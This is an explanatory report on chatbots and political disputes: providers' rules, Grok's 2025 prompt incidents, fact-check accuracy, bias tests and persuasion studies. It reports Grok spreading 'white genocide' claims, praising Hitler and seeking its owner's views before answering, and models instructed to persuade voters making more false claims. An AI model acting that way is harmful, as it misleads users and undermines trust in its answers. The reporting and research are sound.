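The October 2025 text also discourages refusals. OpenAI reasons that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. In an example about Tiananmen Square, a model breaks the rule if it says the subject is beyond its scope, or if it describes the square's monuments but omits the massacre. If a user insists that the model pick a side, it can give an answer that isn't serious. In OpenAI's example, it flips an imaginary coin.

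### Who can override them

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. The next levels, in descending order, are rules that OpenAI can change through a system message, rules that developers can change, and rules that users can change. "Guidelines" are the weakest, because a hint from the context can override them. The rule on objectivity is at the user level, and the rule against avoiding topics is a guideline. A developer can therefore build an app in which OpenAI's model argues against affirmative action by default, and OpenAI acknowledges that the app's users may not know.

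ChatGPT itself has more protection, because OpenAI committed not to let third parties customise it in ways that introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI also committed to being open about significant changes to the model's behaviour, including those made through system messages or because of local laws. It limits how the model can be tailored to particular places but makes an exception for legal compliance, so a government can change the model's answers by changing the law.

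### How the other companies differ

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and credits several Claude models as co-authors. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In an April 2026 post on election safeguards, Anthropic cites the constitution for the principle that Claude should treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor".

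Equal treatment is easier to apply to abortion than to the 2020 election, where equal rigour leads to very unequal conclusions. The January 2026 constitution addresses this by having Claude hold back its own view mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who won't like it. So OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same thing on settled facts. But the trait that Anthropic rewards in training could work against that aim. Many Republicans still deny that Joe Biden won in 2020, so a model that says he did may sound liberal to them.

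xAI's main public guidance on disputes is its system prompts, which are much shorter. In 2026 its public collection covered the main chatbot, search summaries and the feature that explains posts on X, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. The prompts from 2025 dealt mostly with whom to distrust. An early one described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and warned it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and soon extended the warning to X users. It also asked Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

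Those instructions can improve an answer when the press is wrong. But evidence for a settled fact, such as an election result, usually reaches the public through officials, courts and reporters, so a model that discounts those sources has less evidence to use. The "well substantiated" condition leaves Grok to judge how much evidence is enough.

xAI also treats pressure from users differently. Its July 2025 prompt allowed Grok to ignore a user who demanded a partisan answer or a particular format on a subjective political question, and to give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. OpenAI's model can treat such a demand as a game, or argue one side if the user asks. The two companies disagree about who should have the last word on viewpoint. OpenAI mostly leaves it to the user and xAI, at least in that prompt, to the model.

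Google and Meta have published guidance that is far less detailed than the Model Spec. In a short statement of its approach to Gemini, Google says the model should give a balanced overview of several views on political, moral and religious questions, unless the user requests a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to articulate both sides of contentious issues. Meta also has longer internal guidelines, which became public only because Reuters obtained them. Faddoul writes that Meta had loosened its safeguards against racist statements, among other things. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

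All these companies leave the model to decide which kind of question the user has asked, which sources are reliable and which views are significant enough to include. A model that treated ranking presidents on antisemitism as a factual matter, as Missouri's attorney general did, would have had to name a president as the worst, while one that treated it as a value judgement could have described only the criteria.

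Worked examples could guide the model through such cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult ones. OpenAI wants its models to use more judgement in situations the rules don't address. It also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for that person's.

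### Grok in 2025

Careless prompt edits or an owner's strong views can affect what a company's model says, as Grok shows. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had instructed Grok 3 to avoid sources that named Musk or Trump as significant spreaders of misinformation, VentureBeat reported. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee for making the change without approval, and the company removed it. Until then, the instruction could affect any user's answer on the subject, and the user couldn't tell from the answer that sources had been left out.

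The next edit was much more conspicuous. On 14 May, Grok started answering unrelated posts on X, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In February, a South African court had dismissed that idea as imaginary. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person, but it promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

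According to PolitiFact, Musk remained unhappy with Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Within days xAI had added the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims, and on 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The company deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. On 9 July it launched Grok 4.

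Many observers blamed the line that xAI had removed, and the timing supports them. xAI said instead that an update had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, and that these had led Grok to imitate the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. One instruction was to "tell it like it is" and not worry about offending the politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison found that this sentence was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he urged the company to automate the process. If xAI's explanation is right, anyone who studied the published prompts that week would have blamed the wrong sentence.

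Grok 4 soon caused another controversy when users who asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict saw it searching X for Musk's posts before it answered. No published instruction required this. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, and had then looked for what the company or Musk thought. The company changed the prompt so that Grok would stop relying on outside sources for questions about its own preferences. In this case, an owner's views could influence the model without anyone having to edit anything, because the model associated itself with xAI and xAI with Musk.

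Faddoul points out that Grok's supposed bugs all seem to match Musk's politics. That is suspicious, but his control was also imprecise. The May edit was so crude that users noticed within hours. After the July changes, one quiz in the Brookings test still placed Grok on the left, as an "establishment liberal". But a New York Times analysis that Brookings cites found that more than half of Grok's answers to a set of political questions moved right between May and July.

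Even the cause of that shift is uncertain. Brookings attributes it mainly to fine-tuning, a form of post-training, while Hansen pointed to the system prompt. The prompt is the more likely explanation for Musk's overnight change to the answer about Western civilization, because editing a prompt is much faster than fine-tuning. But nobody can separate the effects of the two without access to xAI's records.

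Grok may also look worse than its rivals partly because its mistakes are easier to see. It answers publicly on X, and xAI publishes prompts that reporters can read. The effects of a similar edit to ChatGPT would appear in private conversations, where each user sees only their own answer.

### Changes at OpenAI in 2026

The closest parallels at another provider in 2026 were less dramatic and not openly political. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened the time that ChatGPT's models spent reasoning at some settings, because users preferred faster replies. It also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting of GPT-5.2, which people choose for more careful answers, and didn't restore it until 4 February, 25 days later. The mistake affected how long the model reasoned rather than its viewpoint, but it shows that an unintended change to a default can last for weeks at the largest provider.

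Other changes reached only some users. On 29 October OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people who were signed out or on the free or cheapest plans, according to Releasebot. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. A free user and a Plus user who ask ChatGPT about the same dispute may therefore get different answers.

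## How accurate are the verdicts, and do they lean politically?

Most of what chatbots tell people about public disputes stays in private conversations, where nobody else can check it. The main exception is X, where users can tag Grok or Perplexity's bot under a post and anyone can read the reply. Researchers have collected many of these verdicts and compared them with those of professional fact-checkers.

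### Verdicts in public

The largest collection comes from Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, in a paper first titled *@Grok is this true?* whose title and figures have since changed. The latest version, from September 2026, is cited by Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?* and covers 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The people questioning Grok leaned Republican, while those questioning Perplexity leaned Democratic.

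An earlier version of the paper reports that the two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6% of these posts, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so the verdict depended on which bot the user chose. Republicans and Democrats tended to choose different bots.

To judge accuracy, the researchers hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers matched each other only 59.3% of the time, so a model that perfectly imitated one of them would have matched the others only slightly more often. With 188 posts, the gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance. The earlier version used 100 posts and found a larger gap, 54.5% for the Grok bot and 64.0% for the fact-checkers.

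Grok-3 agrees with fact-checkers about as often as they agree with each other, but that doesn't make it as reliable as they are. Two fact-checkers may differ over whether a post is false or merely misleading, while a bot may rate an invented story as true, and a simple agreement rate counts each as one disagreement. xAI has also replaced Grok-3 several times since.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers disclosed that Grok had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently from each other, but disclosing Perplexity's name had no such effect.

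Wack and Warren studied more recent verdicts. They took a 10% random sample of replies on X from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether something was true, which gave them 47,899 queries. After they dropped deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 questioned posts remained. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those true.

Professional fact-checkers publish far fewer confirmations than Grok does. In a collection of reports from 39 organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true", presumably because fact-checkers choose claims that already look suspicious. Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write notes on posts and rate each other's notes, can't display a note that confirms a post. Someone who doubts an accurate post is therefore much more likely to get a confirmation from Grok than from fact-checkers or Community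 Notes.

The 51.4% figure describes Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. To check them, the researchers gave 600 of the queries to a Perplexity model that searches the web. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The agreement is higher than in the 2025 data partly because this comparison leaves out unclear cases. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than a human check would be, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

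Grok answered 30,390 of the queries about these posts, and 968 of the posts had a displayed Community Note, about one for every thirty Grok answers. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. But a note sits directly under the post, while Grok's replies are further down the thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that the replies typically reached small audiences, so thirty replies may have fewer readers than one note on a popular post.

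Readers also can't easily check most of Grok's replies. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence.

### How often chatbots get facts wrong

Questions about how to vote should be among the easiest for a chatbot, because election offices publish the answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers that seven AI services gave about 63 races in the 2026 midterms. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In total, 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have made someone miss a deadline,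 go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

The results varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Error rates are higher on contested news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a May test in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Forum AI's headline figure was the 90% of election answers that failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". An answer could fail on any one of the three, so that figure is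 a poor measure of accuracy.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reproduces NewsGuard's finding that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they refused to answer fell from 31% to zero. When chatbots did answer in 2024, they repeated the false claim 26% of the time (18/69). Roughly half of the rise therefore came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined. By January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

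| Test | Date | Share of answers with an error | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in the news (beSpacific) | August 2024 | 18% | Replaced since |
| False claims in the news (beSpacific) | August 2025 | 35% | Replaced since |
| False claims in the news (NewsGuard) | January 2026 | over 28% | Replaced since |
| Election questions (The Star) | May 2026 | nearly 36% | Replaced since |
| Voting logistics (Bot Mutiny) | October 2026 | 13.9% | Recent, some updated since |

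These rates don't form a trend, because the questions differ. NewsGuard's January test used ten claims chosen because they were provably false and spreading online. A chatbot that repeats 28% of such claims may make far fewer mistakes on the questions people usually ask.

A test by NPR and NewsGuard in August gave more favourable results. They asked chatbots and the largest search engines 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

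Providers often object that researchers test the wrong product. In August 2026, when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found errors, Google replied that the charity had used outdated Gemini models through a developer interface, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. OpenAI made a similar complaint about ChatGPT. Full Fact answered that outsiders can't tell which version people are using. The two routes can give different results, but the developer version isn't always worse. In the earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the developer interface than as a bot on X.

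### Rival tests of slant

A model has a slant if its answers on a stated test consistently favour one political side. The same model can look balanced on one test and partisan on another.

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire designed for people, as Brookings did with seven chatbots. The results are easy to compare, but the questionnaire forces a choice that the model might not otherwise make. Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026) reports an extreme version from October by the design studio Convovo and its leader, Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. They asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%.

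Both models picked their usual party less often in districts the other party dominates, though still in most of them. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85%), and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (65%). These percentages show how consistently each model leans, but not how strongly. A model that slightly preferred the Democrat in every race would pick Democrats 100% of the time.

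Some of Grok's lean may also have come from its searches. Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in the search results for 23% of Grok's answers, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39%. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

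OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. But voters can also press a chatbot to name a candidate. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates, and four of the five that NPR tested produced a list when pressed.

A second method is to have users judge the answers. In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall wrote more than two dozen political questions of the kind people might ask a chatbot. They showed the models' answers to a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans and asked whether each answer seemed slanted. According to Schaul's summary of the study in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's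 position.

With this method, researchers don't have to decide what counts as left or right, and raters see full answers instead of multiple-choice responses. But it measures only how slanted an answer looks to raters. Raters who hold a false belief may think an accurate answer is slanted, and raters who have never heard an important argument may not notice that an answer leaves it out.

OpenAI and Anthropic use a third method in their own evaluations. They give a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and an essay against them, and compare the replies. A model that writes a strong essay for one side and a hedged one for the other has a slant. OpenAI's test has five prompts on each topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative.

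Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports Anthropic's scores for evenhandedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 both 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Providers have since replaced almost all of these models. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in grading its own models, though it published results that placed two competitors ahead of Claude. The grading is also automated, and a grading model may fail to detect a slant that it shares.

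Paired prompts also don't test which side a model takes when asked directly. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control, then recommend stricter laws to anyone who asks what the government should do. Most people who want a dispute settled will ask the direct question.

A test can also give the model the evidence and check whether it reports that evidence faithfully. Peters and colleagues took German and Dutch parties' positions from official voting guides, for which the parties had explained their own views, so the correct answer is whatever the party wrote. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, a Chinese model, in May and June 2026.

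When the evidence was clear, the models treated parties almost equally, and scores for the seven German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The differences grew when the researchers removed the evidence. GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen flagged the missing evidence but often answered from their training data anyway. Their guesses were mostly right (93% for Claude and 79% for Qwen), but the researchers counted them as failures because parties change their positions and training data goes out of date. Qwen guessed most often about the left-wing party Die Linke, whose score was 28 points below that of the other parties.

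In the test, the models also tended to tone down political language, a distortion that a left–right score would miss. Some of the largest differences between parties involved Die Linke and the far-right AfD. The AfD's score on this measure improved most when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". It isn't obvious which side toning down helps, because it may make a radical party sound more acceptable to moderates while making its message unrecognisable to its own supporters. This result is less certain than the rest because three other models did the grading, without human checks, and they disagreed most about toned-down language.

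Evidence-based tests have the clearest standard of accuracy, but they apply to a narrow task. Reporting the AfD's position on immigration is much easier than determining whether immigration lowers wages.

### The Washington Post's results

In June 2026, the Washington Post put Westwood and colleagues' questions to six models. Schaul, who ran the test, limited answers to 30 words and turned personalisation off. He read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check that the results were stable, he asked each question five more times and had another AI model classify those answers. Its classifications matched his in 98% of cases. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results by model.

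| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | – |
| Gab Arya | 50% | – |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | – |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% |

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google have since replaced the versions in the table, so the percentages may not describe their current chatbots.

GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. It supported higher taxes on the wealthy, a single-payer health system and abolishing the electoral college. These are mainly questions of value. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should describe the main views on such questions without taking a side. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

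Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that it normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit may well have affected the results, but it doesn't force a model to take sides, since Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. A longer answer might include the missing arguments or just more arguments for the same side.

Even models advertised as conservative leaned left. Arya, which Gab says it built on "conservative principles", made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Its answer on transgender rights was purely right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, which The Decoder takes as a sign of deliberate intervention on that topic.

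Other tests found that Grok leans right. In May, Forum AI found that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. In an October test, Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its forced choices. The tests used different questions, and the October test used a newer version of Grok that could search the web, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. A model may favour redistribution when asked about taxes and still recommend Republican candidates after finding conservative voter guides online.

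The evidence for a left lean in OpenAI's models is more consistent. GPT models leaned left in the Post's test and in the forced choices, and they did worse than Claude, Gemini and Grok on Anthropic's paired prompts. Gemini was also balanced in more than one test. Researchers wrote the questions for all three tests, so the results don't show how often ordinary users get slanted answers.

### Slanted sources

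A model with no slant of its own can still give a slanted answer if it relies on partisan websites. In September 2026, NewsGuard tested whether seven chatbots cited sites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of them, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

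ChatGPT cited such a site in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. These percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so Claude and Copilot differ by a single answer. The gap between ChatGPT's 17 answers and Grok's seven is harder to attribute to chance.

Only one of the 168 answers identified a site as partisan. A reader might see a citation to the Alaska Navigator, for example, without learning that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind it. NewsGuard's analysts, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), say voters receive partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries".

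Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. The progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap doesn't show that the models preferred left-wing material. But readers get the same one-sided answer whatever the cause. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its prompts also involved these particular sites, so the combined 48.2% probably overstates how often such sites appear in answers to ordinary election questions.

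An NPR test in October found a similar problem without NewsGuard's involvement. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that when NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Across NPR's questions on competitive House races, about half of ChatGPT's answers cited a site from the Beacon's network, and NPR could not find out who ran it.

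Tests that block web search would miss this kind of slant. A test that scores only an answer's wording would miss it too, because "McCann has published the most detailed plan" sounds like a neutral statement of fact. The statement may even be true, but readers can't tell whether his opponents have plans that no friendly website has written about.

### When balance is inaccurate

Suppose a user asks whether Joe Biden won the 2020 election. One model's answer is, "Yes. Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232, and courts rejected claims that fraud changed the result." Another model's answer is, "Democrats say Biden won, while many Republicans say fraud gave him the presidency." The first answer is accurate. The second accurately describes opinion, but it presents a settled fact as an open question.

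Most of the tests would nevertheless favour the second answer.

| Test | "Yes, Biden won" | "The parties disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Counts as agreement with Democrats | Counts as neutral |
| User ratings | Looks slanted to people who deny the result | Looks fairer to them, but evasive to others |
| Paired prompts | Uneven, if the model also corrects a request to explain why Trump won | Even |
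| The Post's scoring | Only one side's position | Both sides |
| Supplied evidence | Correct, if the evidence is the certified count | Incorrect |

Only the test with supplied evidence clearly rewards accuracy here, and it isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose the evidence. A person who rejects the certified count because she distrusts election officials will also reject a test that uses that count as the answer key.

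The effect on a model's overall score depends on how many of the test's questions have a settled answer that one party disputes. If three out of 30 do, an accurate model that is balanced on everything else will look slanted on 10% of its answers. A model that gives both sides every time will score zero, the best possible score. A provider that trains its model to improve this score would therefore teach it to hedge about facts.

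This problem can't explain a result as large as GPT-5.5's 80%. No evidence could establish that the United States should abolish the electoral college, so a model that recommends abolishing it has taken a side. The Decoder argues that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and in those cases a one-sided answer may be defensible. But that defence has to be made separately for each question, and it doesn't apply to tax rates or the death penalty.

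Gemini's score has the opposite weakness. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. The scoring counts this as balance, but someone who thinks wars of conquest are plainly wrong would call it a failure. OpenAI's rules similarly forbid neutrality about slavery. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, says neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about", and she worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

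Test designers could score answers on settled facts for accuracy and answers on questions of value for balance, and report the two scores separately. That would stop a model from gaining points for hedging about the election. The designers would still have to decide which questions are settled, and people who disagreed with their choices would have reason to call the test biased.

The same difficulty affects verdicts on real posts. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people. The simplest explanation is that these accounts posted more false claims, particularly since Grok reached the same result as Perplexity even though its owner wants it to resist liberal bias. The bots could also share a bias,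 because they learned from much the same text and often rely on the same news sources. But if the posts do differ in accuracy, requiring equal numbers of "false" verdicts for both parties would make the bots wrong more often.

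## Do the answers change what people believe?

A slanted or mistaken answer does little harm if users ignore it. Researchers have mostly studied chatbots' influence by telling a model to persuade people and measuring how far their opinions move. In these experiments, a few minutes of conversation can shift opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. But most people who ask a chatbot a question aren't talking to a model told to persuade them, and ordinary answers appear to have much smaller effects.

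### Models told to persuade

Two large studies appeared on 4 December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature. The Science paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), studied 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it with one of 19 models, which the researchers had told which side to argue for. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues.

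On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, with a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

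Across all conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, but nearly 30% of the claims made using it were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. A model that has to produce two dozen factual claims in a conversation may run out of accurate ones. Checking the facts wouldn't solve the whole problem. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

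An ordinary product update can make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive.

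*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a Nature paper by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested whether a model could change people's views of candidates, which are usually harder to change than views on obscure policies. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a 2025 Nature commentary by Vargiu and Nai, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

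The effects were larger in other votes. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found an average effect of ten points, according to the website Brewminate. In Massachusetts, a conversation about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than ten points. Most Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, which may explain why their views of the candidates moved less.

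Lin and colleagues told the models to stick to the facts, but in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to the abstract reprinted by Rand (2025) in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. If so, the same weakness could affect ordinary answers about those candidates, though the experiment didn't test that.

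### From the survey to the election

Participants in the Nature study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put them on guard. However, a referee for the paper objected that people who agree to a political chat as part of a paid survey may be unusually open to one. Another referee pointed out that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 hasn't changed sides. The study measured what people said about the candidates but didn't check whether or how they voted.

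The effect on the electorate depends heavily on how many people have such conversations. About 13% of British voters consulted chatbots about the 2024 election. If each of them had one conversation that moved them three points towards the same party, and a third of that shift lasted, the average across the whole electorate would move by roughly 0.13 points (0.13 × 3 × 1/3). Repeated conversations might add up to more, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will have long, fact-heavy political arguments with a chatbot unless they are paid to.

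Researchers also disagree about how much the conversation itself adds to persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that tailoring matters little, but found a large advantage for conversation.

Part of the difficulty is that participants help to write the conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot and will probably have very different exchanges with it. Random assignment therefore reveals the effect of sending people to a chatbot, but not the effect of what they discuss with it. Hackenburg and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they randomly chose which models received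 instructions to use facts. Their finding that each extra claim is associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion is less secure.

### Models that just answer

People seldom use AI to argue about politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that 89.5% of users' political messages asked for information, help with writing or help with documents. For these users, the model's default answers matter more than its ability to persuade when instructed to.

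The best test of ordinary answers comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 British participants to rate true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model.

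The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* compared people who did research with chatbots to people who used search. Both groups came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones. Chatbot users took 18 minutes and search users took 20. The estimated effect of doing research was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. The paper concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

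The trial is weaker evidence that people learn equally from chatbots and search than the paper suggests. Before running it, the researchers decided to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The paper treats this as support for equality because the interval covers the whole negligible range, but the usual test of equivalence requires the interval to fit inside that range. The data are compatible with chatbots teaching people anywhere from about a third less to about half more than search, but they make it unlikely that these chatbots left people worse informed than before.

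American results are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no internet access, and about as much as people who used Google. Renault and colleagues similarly found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate.

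A chatbot can also influence opinions while it informs. In the British trial, people who researched topics with a chatbot came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. Many models lean left, but using a search engine had nearly the same effect. The evidence on these topics may have favoured progressive views, or the web and the models may share a slant, and the trial doesn't show which.

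In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues used system prompts that told GPT-4o either to persuade users or to support whatever they already believed. Neither prompt changed people's beliefs more than the default did. This seems hard to reconcile with the large effects reported in Science. One possible reason is that the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects could cancel out when averaged across people. Participants also had a research task, and may have paid more attention to the facts than to the model's conclusion.

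Apart from some follow-up surveys, all of these studies lasted minutes, and they used models that providers have since replaced. A provider could learn much more by changing its default for a random group of users and surveying them months later, an experiment that outside researchers can't run on ChatGPT.

### How a small tilt could spread

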